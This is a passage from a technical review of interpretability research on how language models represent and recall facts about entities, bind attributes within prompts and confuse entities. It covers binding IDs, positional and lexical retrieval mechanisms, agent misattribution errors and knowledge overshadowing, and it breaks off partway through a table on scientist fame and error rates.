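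The other test used entities that go by several names, and the models scored 0.66 to 0.8. They did worst when the names looked very different. For example, the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia has also been called Taugrés, and Llama 2 7B's F1 score for it was only 0.5.

These scores may overstate how well the models separate entities. Sakata and colleagues reduced each vector to 20 dimensions because even random vectors can look well separated in thousands of dimensions. They used linear discriminant analysis, which chooses the directions that best separate groups with known labels, so the scores show only that a mention's entity can be decoded from its vector. Simple word vectors that ignore context scored much lower, so the method alone does not explain the separation.

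In one of two further experiments on outputs, Llama 2 7B completed sentences such as "[X] was founded in" with different names for the same organization. It gave its most common answer 71% of the time when an organization's names looked alike, but only 39% of the time when they looked very different. Overlapping vectors could explain this, but the very different names may also be rarer, and the model may have learned less about them. Each group had only 20 organizations.

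In the other experiment, the researchers took the vector for a mention of an entity, such as San Diego, and inserted it into a question asking whether "X" referred to San Diego or San Francisco. Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time at best, where guessing would give 50%. How well an entity was separated only weakly predicted how often the model identified it (the correlation was 0.18).

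The clustering scores also average over thousands of entities, most of which are easy to tell apart, so a model can score high even if the closest pairs, the kind Hu and colleagues chose for TrapQA, overlap considerably. Sakata and colleagues point out that if a model confuses Barack and Michelle Obama, the test can't detect it unless both are in the data.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for *entity cells*, single MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest candidates for 99% of 200 popular entities were in the first six layers. The researchers also found some specific cases of overlap, although this was not their aim.

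Some of these neurons strongly affected the model's recall. When the researchers reversed and amplified the activation of Barack Obama's neuron, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump barely changed. This suppression had a similarly specific effect for 131 of the 200 entities. The researchers also replaced names with an "X" and activated the named entity's neuron there. On questions the model had answered correctly with the name present, the right answer was among its top five tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

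Their published list assigns one neuron to both Japan and the Empire of Japan, another to both Troy and Helen of Troy, and a third to both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method measures activity at the last token, so each neuron may respond partly to that word. But the neuron for Obama also responded to most misspellings of his name, and the neuron for Paris responded to the city's name in several languages, so spelling can't be the whole explanation.

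A shared neuron does not show that the model confuses Helen with Troy, because other neurons may separate them. Yona and colleagues did not test for this kind of confusion. The causal effects were much weaker and less consistent in most of the other models they tested.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Enrichment is less orderly than the 2023 account suggested. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied 2,000 correctly completed prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they froze the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, the model no longer needed to process the name after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which confirms that enrichment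 happens early.

The researchers then searched for the smallest set of layers that the name had to pass through. No single layer held the fact. The sets averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the input, and often skipped layers. For 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen, they also found a different set that worked, usually longer and deeper in the model. They could not tell whether the models use these alternatives in ordinary runs.

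The finished vector was often not enough by itself. When all later layers received it but everything earlier was replaced with data from another entity, Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56%. Later positions must therefore also draw on earlier versions of the subject's vector, which complicates the view that one enriched vector holds everything the model needs.

The role of MLP sublayers also varies between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* Early MLP sublayers were the most important for recall in GPT models and most Llama models. In Qwen models, restoring the early attention outputs after disrupting the subject's name had an especially large effect on recall.

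However, the result depended on the test. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, disabling the attention layer with the most concentrated effect reduced recovery by only 8%, while disabling the corresponding MLP layer reduced it by 84%. Choe and colleagues think that information takes other paths when one attention layer is blocked. When they blocked attention completely over several early layers, recall fell substantially. Recall in Qwen therefore seems to depend on attention as well as on early MLP sublayers.

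Models that process images provide another test of enrichment. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared text models with vision models built on them. In the text models, recall depended on early layers at the entity's tokens and on later layers at the end of the prompt. When a picture replaced the name, three LLaVA-family models used only the later layers. The paper tested whether the missing early step was to blame by copying early MLP outputs from the underlying text model into the vision model. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sets of layers even with a picture.

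Later studies support the finding that information moves to the final position. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the attention knockout with English and non-English prompts, and found that for both, information from the subject and the relation reached the last token in layers 10 to 20. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), Popovič and Färber trained linear probes on what each attention head adds just before the answer. The probes picked the right relation out of five about 90% of the time in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The relation can therefore be decoded there, though the model may not use it to produce the answer.

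### Choosing between facts about the same entity

The work closest to conflation is *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, in which Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied how a model chooses between competing answers it has learned. They used unfinished sentences such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and included a fact only if the model answered correctly for at least two years that have different answers.

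The year affected the answer by two routes. From the first few layers to the middle of the network, the tokens of Ronaldo's name picked up information about the year. When the researchers patched the vector at the end of the name from one year's prompt into another's, the logit for the first year's answer rose, the logit for the second year's answer fell, and the logits for other years' answers changed little. So the same name can have a vector that already favours one fact over another.

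In the other route, which bypassed the name, the final position attended directly to the year from the middle layers onward, and MLP sublayers in the upper layers turned this signal into support for the right team. Transferring only this signal between prompts recovered 37–49% of the logit difference, but almost none when the MLP outputs stayed fixed.

The effects of the two routes were close to additive, as Chughtai and colleagues' account would predict. In three models, the gains with each route open alone added up to within 5% of the gain with both open. In the fourth, they added up to 7% less. The models used both routes for most questions.

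Niwa and colleagues also tested the extraction step. They selected the attention heads whose attention to the subject changed most with the relation, and removed only what those heads read from the end of the subject's name. This changed the model's top answer in 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% for randomly chosen heads that contributed a similar amount. The result is causal evidence that newer models also use the extraction step Geva and colleagues described in GPT-2 and GPT-J.

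The route through the name works only if the year comes first. In TrapQA prompts the constraint follows the names, so if it works like a year, the model can't use this route. Putting the constraint before the names would show whether the order contributes to the errors. Niwa and colleagues studied only years and always placed them before the name, so their experiments don't settle the question.

Combining separate signals also has theoretical support. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer, attention-only model can recall facts in a simplified setting. One head handles the relation, and another attends to the subject and filters out other subjects' attributes. A large trained model may use a more complicated mechanism.

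### Evidence from larger models

The largest model Choe and colleagues studied had 14 billion parameters. Niwa and colleagues stopped at 8 billion, partly because their interventions require about 150 times as much computation per example as an ordinary prediction. Most of the evidence about much larger models comes from their outputs.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) compared 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and found that recall quality rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Size alone accounted for 79% of the variation. Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts Gemma 3 failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. But failures to recall encoded facts became more common, peaking at 40% without thinking and 33% with it, partly because a fact can count as a recall failure only once the model has encoded it.

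## How does a model keep attributes attached to the right entity within a prompt?

A model can recall what it learned about an entity in training, but prompts also contain new facts. When a prompt describes several entities, the model has to track which attributes belong to which entity. Researchers call this *binding*.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, use the example of Alice, who lives in the capital of France, and Bob, who lives in the capital of Thailand. The model has to say which city Bob lives in. It can learn from training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the prompt links this Bob with Thailand, so the model has to represent that link in its activations.

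A binding error can therefore produce a wrong answer even when recall works. If the model attaches Alice's country, France, to Bob, it will correctly recall the capital of France and answer "Paris" for Bob, which conflates the two people. Binding may also matter after recall, since a model that has retrieved both Witten's and Einstein's awards still has to keep them apart. Most experiments, however, use attributes stated in the prompt.

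### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt propose that models solve this problem with tags, which they call *binding IDs*. The model gives Alice and France one tag, and Bob and Thailand another. To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the attribute whose tag matches his. Each tag is a vector that the model adds to its representation of the word:

vector at "Bob" = Bob + entity tag 2

vector at "Thailand" = Thailand + attribute tag 2

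To test this, they estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging activations over 500 samples, so that the particular names and countries cancelled out. They then used this difference to swap the two countries' tags in LLaMA-30B without changing the prompt. If the theory was right, the model should now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

Accuracy, measured against the original prompt, fell from 99–100% to 0–3%. Swapping the tags on the two names had the same effect. Swapping the tags on both the names and the countries made them match again, and accuracy returned to 97–99%. Random vectors of the same size changed almost nothing. This is strong causal evidence, because the intervention both broke the binding and repaired it as predicted.

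The tags also seem to generalize across tasks. In a version with three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags and replaced them with ones estimated from a task about favourite foods. The model then answered 80% of questions correctly, where guessing would give 33%. In another test, on LLaMA-13B, they varied the distance between two tags. Accuracy dropped to about 50% when the tags were close together, so the model could no longer match attributes to entities.

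The swaps worked better in larger models, but models don't use binding IDs for every task. In a multiple-choice task that listed the options before the question, a 13-billion-parameter model stored each option's letter and text together, without a shared tag.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) repeated a version of the swap. They trained models the size of GPT-2 Small on sequences with the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall". The real sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so the models could not memorize the answers. Li and Webb changed the vector at the final token rather than the stored pairs, replacing the average for questions about one pair with the average for questions about the other. The models then gave the other entity's attribute 100% of the time, even for entities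 that were not used to estimate the averages.

The result depended on varied training data. When every token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute, the swap worked 44% of the time. With a vocabulary of five tokens, it worked 23% of the time. A network without attention also reached 100%, so attention isn't necessary for learning such tags. The experiment supports the idea of binding IDs, but it used only two pairs and models far simpler than the ones people talk to.

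With two pairs, a tag might mean little more than "first" or "second". *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found a part of the activations that mainly encodes the order of entities and attributes, and showed that it causally affects binding. But when Feng and Steinhardt changed where words appeared to be in the prompt after the model had processed them, the answers stayed almost the same. Both results make sense if the model numbers each pair while reading and stores the number with the words.

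### Three ways to find the answer

Numbering works well for two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 pairs and found that models combine numbering with two other methods. For example, a prompt might say that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then ask what Tim loves.

The *positional mechanism* uses the pair's number. Tim is in the fourth pair, so the model retrieves the food in the fourth pair. The *lexical mechanism* uses the word in the question, "Tim", and retrieves the food that goes with it.

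The *reflexive mechanism* uses a pointer to the answer itself. When a model reads "Tim loves tea", it stores a pointer to "Tim" at "tea". When "tea" appears again in a question about who loves tea, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it back to "Tim". The model needs this pointer because each position can draw only on earlier ones. The vector at "Tim" can't contain information about tea, so the model can't search for a name marked with "tea".

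All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a way to separate them. They wrote a second prompt that listed Ann second, said she loved pie, and asked what she loves. Just before the model retrieved the answer, they saved the vector at the last position and patched it into the first prompt. If the model followed the number, it would answer "jam", the second food in the original list. If it followed the name, it would answer "ale", and if it followed the pointer, it would answer "pie".

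With 20 groups of entities, Google's Gemma 2 2B relied almost exclusively on the number when the number indicated a position at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, the number accounted for only about 20% of answers. The name or the pointer determined many of the others, and which mattered more depended on whether the question asked for the last or the first item in a group. Most of the remaining answers were items close to the position the number indicated.

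Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized the combination in a formula for the score of each item i in the list:

score(i) = w₁ × N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ × [i = l] + w₃ × [i = r]

The number, the name and the pointer indicate positions p, l and r in the list, respectively. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the name and the pointer each support exactly one item. N is a bell curve centred on p, so the number also supports nearby items. The curve's width, σ, is largest for positions in the middle of the list. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the strength of each signal, and w₂ and w₃ vary with position.

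The formula's predictions scored about 0.95 against Gemma's output probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only an exact number scored 0.44, worse than treating all the items as equally likely (0.50).

The bell curve widens because the model's numbers for middle positions are hard to tell apart. Probes trained to read a group's number from the activations separated the first and last groups easily, but the middle ones overlapped, especially in longer lists. This resembles Feng and Steinhardt's result with tags too close together. Text length was not the main cause, since adding neutral sentences to make shorter lists as long as a list of 20 changed the results only slightly.

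### A worked example

Suppose we tell a model in a prompt that Ann loves ale, Bea loves bread, Cal loves cake, Dan loves dates, Eve loves eggs, Fay loves figs and Gus loves grapes, then ask what Dan loves. The scores below are invented, but the first column follows the bell curve in the formula. The scores omit the pointer because the name matters more for this kind of question.

| Food | Number only | Number and name | Name signal lost, "eggs" favoured |
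|---|---|---|---|
| ale | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| bread | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| cake | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| dates | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| eggs | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| figs | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| grapes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the number alone, "dates" is still the most likely, but at only 39%, compared with 21% each for "cake" and "eggs". Adding the name raises the score for "dates" by 4 points and its probability to 97%.

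If the name signal fails, a little support from another source can decide the answer. In the last column, one extra point puts "eggs" ahead of "dates". The same point would not be enough for "grapes", which is too far from Dan's place in the list. The most likely wrong answer is therefore the immediate neighbour with more support from other sources. Feng and Steinhardt observed a general preference for later attributes, which could be one such source and would favour "eggs" over "cake".

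With a narrow bell curve, the same formula might give "ale" 9 points and "bread" 1.2 for Ann. The number alone would then be enough, so losing the name signal would hardly matter.

Errors of this kind are rare in short, clean prompts because the signals agree. In one task, Gemma answered 98% of the questions correctly when the researchers changed nothing. But when they spread the list across about 10,000 tokens of filler, the name signal weakened, and the number carried almost no information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why models often make poor use of information in the middle of long documents.

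The same overall pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but most of them were tested on only two of the ten tasks. Only Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B were tested on all ten.

### What the model stores about the previous entity

So far, each word has carried information about its own pair. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether a single token can also carry information about another entity, and whether the model uses that information.

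The researchers wrote 10,000 prompts for Qwen3-32B, each describing eight characters with four sentences per character. Each character's description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They recorded the residual stream in layer 45 of 64 at the full stop ending each sentence, and trained a probe to identify the trait of every character described up to that point.

An ordinary linear probe looks for a trait in one direction only. But "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" might have different directions. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a *multi-slot probe* with four linear classifiers, or *slots*. For each character, a second set of trained weights decides how much each slot should count at a given token:

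prediction = softmax(α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₃ + α₄z₄)

Each z is one slot's scores for the 15 traits, and the α values are the slots' weights, which add up to 1. The slots had no preassigned meanings.

One slot specialized in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the character just before. The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. It did worse on characters further back, except for the first one in the list. Averaged over all characters and positions, accuracy rose from 30% with one slot to 47% with two and 56% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing. The weights of the current-entity and prior-entity slots had a correlation of 0.11, so the two slots read largely separate directions.

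The probe can decode information about the previous character. To find out whether the model uses that information, Bogdan and Lindsey ran four tests on short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave."

The first question was who came after Alice. They ran a second prompt in which Alice and Carol had swapped places, so David came after Alice. Then they patched the activations from Bob's and David's sentences in the second prompt into the model's run on the first. Those sentences had the same words in both prompts, and only the characters before them differed. The patch shifted the model's answer from Bob towards David, so the model uses information about the previous character to work out the order.

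In the second test, the model had to say whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. At the word "cool", the researchers steered the input to the MLP sublayers towards "the previous character is uncool". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering the other way made it less likely.

The other two tests asked about individual characters. In one, the model had to say whether anyone in the list was tall. Patching in Alice's own sentence from a prompt where she was tall pushed the model towards "yes". Patching in Bob's sentence from that prompt had almost no effect, although information about Alice's trait is present there too. In the other test, the model had to name the tall character, and again its answer followed changes to the sentences that described the characters but not changes to the sentences after them.

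| Question | Changing the character's own sentence | Changing the next character's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | changes the answer | changes the answer |
| Is anyone tall? | changes the answer | almost no effect |
| Who is tall? | changes the answer | almost no effect |

So the same kind of information can affect a model's answer to one question but not to another. This is relevant to higher-stakes tasks, including one that pairs entities with obligations, where probes recover the correct binding even when the model answers incorrectly.

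When the researchers changed Bob's sentence, they left Alice's in place, so the model could still read her trait directly from it. The results show that the model relies on Alice's sentence when it is available, but they don't show whether it could use Bob's if Alice's were missing or unreliable.

### When two pairs share one word

Bogdan and Lindsey then looked for prompts in which the model would have to store two pairings in one place. They used sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model had to continue a statement such as "Alice is the one who prepares" with "food" or "drinks".

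The words "Alice prepares" don't specify what she prepares. That comes only with "food", which also completes the statement about Bob, so the easiest place for the model to store both pairings is at "food" or just after it.

Many capable models struggle with these sentences, which people find easy. Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama 3.3 70B, also made regular mistakes. Bogdan and Lindsey list GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models that struggle. A model could score 75% by storing one pairing for each object and guessing the other, so even that score would not show that it had solved the task.

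Two control conditions suggest that the shared word is the cause. Most models were nearly perfect when each pairing had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets the model store one pairing at each name. The profiles in Scientist QA similarly keep each scientist's attributes in a separate block, which may be one reason errors almost disappeared when the prompt included the profiles.

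Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistently successful. Bogdan and Lindsey could not examine these models' activations, so they don't know how the models do it. The models might store two complete pairings at the same token, or keep them in separate slots that they can search freely. They might also spread the pairings over neighbouring tokens, for example one at "food" and the other at the full stop.

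The models had to answer immediately in these tests. A model that thinks first can often rewrite the sentence as two simpler ones, so that each pairing appears separately. The failure is therefore clearest when a model answers without thinking, and the newer models show that it is not a fixed limit of transformers.

### Agents that choose one item and describe another

Binding errors also cause practical problems for *agents*, language models that use tools such as a product search and read the results before answering. An agent might recommend one pair of headphones but give the battery life of a different pair from the same search. *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) studies this kind of error.

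They call the item that the agent settles on the *anchor*. A claim about the anchor counts as a *Phantom Merge* if nothing the agent saw about that item supports it and the claim fits at least one of these descriptions:

- *Cross-entity misattribution:* the claim is true of another item that the agent saw.
- *Constraint-to-anchor projection:* the user asked for the attribute, and the agent says that the item has it.
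- *Anchor-slot fabrication:* neither of the above applies, and the claim contradicts what the agent saw about the item.

Zhu and colleagues separately count "pure hallucinations", which are claims that have no identifiable source and don't contradict anything the agent saw about the item. Only cross-entity misattribution is clearly a conflation. In a constraint-to-anchor projection, the attribute comes from the user's request and may not belong to any item.

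Zhu and colleagues tested four open models on a shopping benchmark and on customer service tasks for an airline, a telecom company and a retailer. The table shows the share of runs with at least one Phantom Merge and, in parentheses, the share of Phantom Merge claims that were cross-entity misattributions.

| Model | Shopping | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 46.8% (29.5%) | 18.6% (26.4%) | 54.1% (100%) | 3.1% (69.0%) |
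| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.8% (1.6%) | 5.1% (0%) | 27.4% (100%) | 2.5% (3.6%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41.7% (2.6%) | 4.5% (0%) | 0.6% (62.5%) | 0.4% (0%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33.0% (10.9%) | 34.0% (0%) | 11.7% (0%) | 16.5% (4.2%) |

The overall rates are a poor measure of conflation without the figures in parentheses. Mixtral had a Phantom Merge in 34% of its airline runs, but none of the claims was a cross-entity misattribution. In the telecom tasks, all of Qwen's and Llama's Phantom Merges were cross-entity misattributions, so Qwen gave the chosen entity another entity's attribute in more than half of its runs.

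Zhu and colleagues selected the 2,000 shopping runs to emphasize cases with several items, so the shopping figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in general. They sampled the 1,000 runs in each of the other areas from the benchmark's ordinary tasks. People labelled the shopping runs. GPT-5.6 Astra labelled the others in two independent passes, and people checked a sample of its labels.

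These rates measure errors in what the agents wrote and don't show what caused them. Agents often work with many similar items spread across long tool results, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the signals for retrieving a pair weaken under those conditions. But nobody has yet traced a Phantom Merge to a blurred number or a lost name signal, and some of the errors may have other causes.

An agent can choose correctly and still give an incorrect description. Depending on the model, 29.6% to 55.6% of correctly completed shopping runs still contained a Phantom Merge. Qwen's figure in the telecom tasks was 17.1%, but that is only about seven runs, since it completed only about 41 of the 1,000 tasks correctly.

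## Why does the wrong association win?

If each candidate's logit is a sum of contributions, the model confuses two entities when the wrong name's total is higher than the right name's. The leading explanation is that some associations appear far more often than others in training, and a common one may determine the answer even when a rare one is correct for the prompt.

### Knowledge overshadowing

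Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gave this effect its name, *knowledge overshadowing*. They treat a prompt as a combination of conditions. Condition A overshadows condition B if adding B hardly changes the probability of the output y:

p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

In the Fermi example, A would be the description of a physicist connected with special relativity, and B would be the word "not". A model that in effect skips the "not" will answer "Einstein".

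The first search for examples used OLMo-7B, a model with public training text. When asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model replied that the question referred to Albert Einstein. The training text contained 11,365 affirmative mentions and 7,265 negated ones. These counts fit the explanation, but the ratio is only 1.6 to 1, and a single, oddly worded question is weak evidence.

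The stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers created the imbalance themselves. They *fine-tuned* existing models, meaning that they trained them further, on invented facts in fixed proportions. A follow-up by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, set out a notation for this design:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X_share | tokens that both kinds of prompt contain | a question about where an event took place |
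| x_a | the part that calls for the common answer | a musician discovers jazz |
| Y_a | the common answer | Dubai |
| x_b | the part that calls for the rare answer | a company moves its headquarters |
| Y_b | the rare answer | Istanbul |

In this example the training set has five events in Dubai and one in Istanbul. Overshadowing occurs if the model answers "Dubai" to the question about the company. The researchers measure it with a relative error rate:

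R = p(Y_a | X_share, x_b) / p(Y_a | X_share, x_a)

If a model answers "Dubai" to 90% of the prompts where Dubai is right and to 45% of those where Istanbul is right, R is 45/90, or 50%. Dividing by the first rate adjusts for models that haven't fully learned the common answer.

These are some of the 2024 results, by the ratio of common to rare statements:

| Facts and model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
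|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event locations, Llama 2 7B | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Event locations, Pythia-410M | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |
| Negated questions, Llama 2 7B | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Random tokens, Llama 2 7B | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Random tokens, Pythia-160M | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |

The researchers set the proportions, so the results are evidence that a more lopsided training set causes more errors of this kind, even though every statement in it is true within the experiment.

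However, neither study used a separate question to check whether the model could state the rare fact. A model that answers "Dubai" for the company's move may never have learned the correct answer, Istanbul. The experiments therefore show that imbalance produces wrong answers, but not that it makes a model override a fact it can state. Scientist QA includes such check questions but does not control the training data.

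### A law for the error rate

The 2025 study trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens and varied three quantities. *Relative popularity*, P, is m/n, where m is the number of training statements with the common answer and n the number with the rare one. *Relative length*, L, compares the whole prompt with its distinctive part:

L = (length of X_share + length of x_b) / length of x_b

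In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" distinguishes the prompt from a more common one about politicians. The two prompts share the other six words, so L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. The third quantity, S, is the number of parameters in the model.

Zhang and colleagues found that R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity when they held the other two fixed:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

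R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

The Greek letters set how steeply the error rate rises, and the constants P_c, L_c and S_c set where each line starts. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in popularity adds the same number of percentage points to the error rate.

In the 2024 event-location results for Llama 2 7B, R rose by 23.2 points between 10:1 and 100:1. A straight line between those points, with the ratio on a log scale, predicts 60.4% at 25:1 and 67.4% at 50:1, close to the measured 59.4% and 67.8%. The fit is worse for Pythia-160M on random tokens, where the same method predicts 66.2% and 81.0% but the measured rates were 74.2% and 92.6%. The trend must also level off eventually, because the Llama 2 line would pass 100% at about 1,300:1, and real training text surely contains associations more lopsided than that.

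The researchers then used the lines from the random-token experiments to predict error rates for models that they fine-tuned on ordinary sentences about times, places, negation and logic. The predictions were good for lines fitted to meaningless sequences, with an average error of 8.0% of the true rate, or about 4 points for a true rate of 50%.

Their evidence on length in deployed models is more limited. When asked the chance that a dead cat put in Schrödinger's box is alive, GPT-4o correctly answered 0%, but it answered 50% when a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead". In the Fermi prompt, if "not" is the only distinctive word, L is 20 when measured in words, so the prompt would be a hard case under the law. But a few striking answers can't show how much length matters in models of that size.

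The claim that overshadowing increases with model size is also uncertain. In the 2024 random-token experiment, average error rates for Pythia models stayed between 77% and 79% from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters and reached 82% only at 2.8 billion. Most of the apparent effect of size came from comparing different model families, which also differ in what they learned before the experiment.

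Zhang and colleagues propose that the model overgeneralizes, learning the common pattern so well that it applies it where it doesn't belong. They found that stronger weight decay, a training penalty that usually helps models generalize, raised the error rate, which supports this explanation. Both studies derive a bound under which error on the popular statements shrinks as m and L grow. Because the bound covers only popular statements, it doesn't prove that the model does worse on rare ones. If overgeneralization is the cause, a correction could compare the model's output with and without the rare words and favour whatever depends on them. Both studies propose contrastive decoding methods based on this idea.

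### The key-task model

Hu and colleagues give a more general account of how frequency could override a constraint. In their theory, a *key* is a feature of the prompt that indicates the kind of problem, and a *task* is what the model retrieves or does in response. For example, a person asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The key "50 metres" suggests walking, but the key "car wash" requires bringing the car.

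A key and a task together form a path. For a prompt z, the model's probability for an answer y is an average over all paths, weighted by how probable the model takes each one to be:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

Before the prompt has any influence, each path has a prior weight π(k, t) = π(k) × π(t | k), taken from how often the key appears in training and how often the task accompanies it. If k* and t* form the correct path to answer y*, and kₛ and tₛ form a shortcut to the wrong answer yₛ, the theorem is:

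P(yₛ | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)] ≳ 1

The first bracket compares how common the two paths are, and the second compares how firmly each leads to its own answer. The sign ≳ means "at least roughly".

For example, suppose text linking special relativity to its author is three times as common as text about who did not formulate it, and that 60% of the first kind requires naming the author, while 20% of the second requires naming somebody else. The shortcut path is then 3 × (60% / 20%) = 9 times as common. If both paths lead to their respective answers equally strongly, the second bracket is 1, and the model makes "Einstein" nine times as probable as "Fermi".

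This calculation leaves out the most important part of the prompt, the words "did not formulate". Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of the two paths by how much better the prompt fits one than the other, and these words fit the correct path much better. If they fit it 20 times better, the odds for Einstein fall from 9:1 to 0.45:1, and the model answers Fermi.

The theorem assumes that once the prompt has narrowed the choice to two keys, nothing else in the prompt changes the odds between them. It makes a similar assumption for tasks. A shortcut is also, by definition, the more common path. The wrong path therefore starts out more likely and the constraint can't change that, so the theorem comes close to assuming its result.

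Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption doesn't always hold. They think it holds for pairs of keys that rarely appear together in training, so the model never learned which one matters when both are present. This is a reasonable, testable guess about when a model will neglect a constraint, but nobody has yet measured how often the keys in TrapQA questions appear together in training.

An extension in the paper's appendix is more useful because it lets the prompt change each path's weight, multiplying or dividing it by at most a factor B. The shortcuts then keep the larger total weight whenever their combined prior weight is more than B² times that of the correct paths. In the example above, the shortcut remains at least 9/4 = 2.25 times as heavy when B = 2, but its lead is no longer guaranteed when B = 3. The theory's prediction therefore depends on how far a constraint can move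 the odds, which researchers could try to estimate. Even DeepSeek without thinking chose the right scientist on 63% of the questions, so either constraints often move the odds far enough or the shortcuts are weaker than the theory supposes.

The proof also drops a factor that can change the result. Since the theory considers only two tasks, their shares under each key should be rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose that under the shortcut key, the shortcut task has a 60% share and the correct task 20%, which rescale to 75% and 25%. Under the correct key, suppose the correct task has a 20% share and the shortcut task 5%, which rescale to 80% and 20%. The tasks then contribute a ratio of 75/80, or 0.94, instead of 3, and the odds for Einstein are 2.8 instead of 9. If the keys were equally common, the shortcut would narrowly lose, but the published inequality would still put it ahead by a factor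 of three. Hu and colleagues set this factor aside because it is bounded and doesn't depend on the prompt, but it can meet both conditions without being close to 1.

It is also unclear what counts as a key. In the formal assumptions, the keys are the two candidates, which would make the better-known candidate the shortcut. In the discussion of Fermi, the keys are the affirmative and negated statements about relativity. The two readings lead to different predictions, one of which can be tested with Scientist QA.

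### Fame does not predict the errors

If models simply preferred famous names, they should make more mistakes when the wrong scientist is the more famous one. Hu and colleagues gave each scientist a fame score, averaging the length of their Wikipedia page, its views from 2020 to 2025 and its number of external links, after putting all three on a common scale. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions. These are the error rates:

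| Model | Thinking | Wrong scientist not more famous | Wrong scientist more famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 8.8% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 41.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 13.2% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | low | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | high | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 13.5% | 8.2% |

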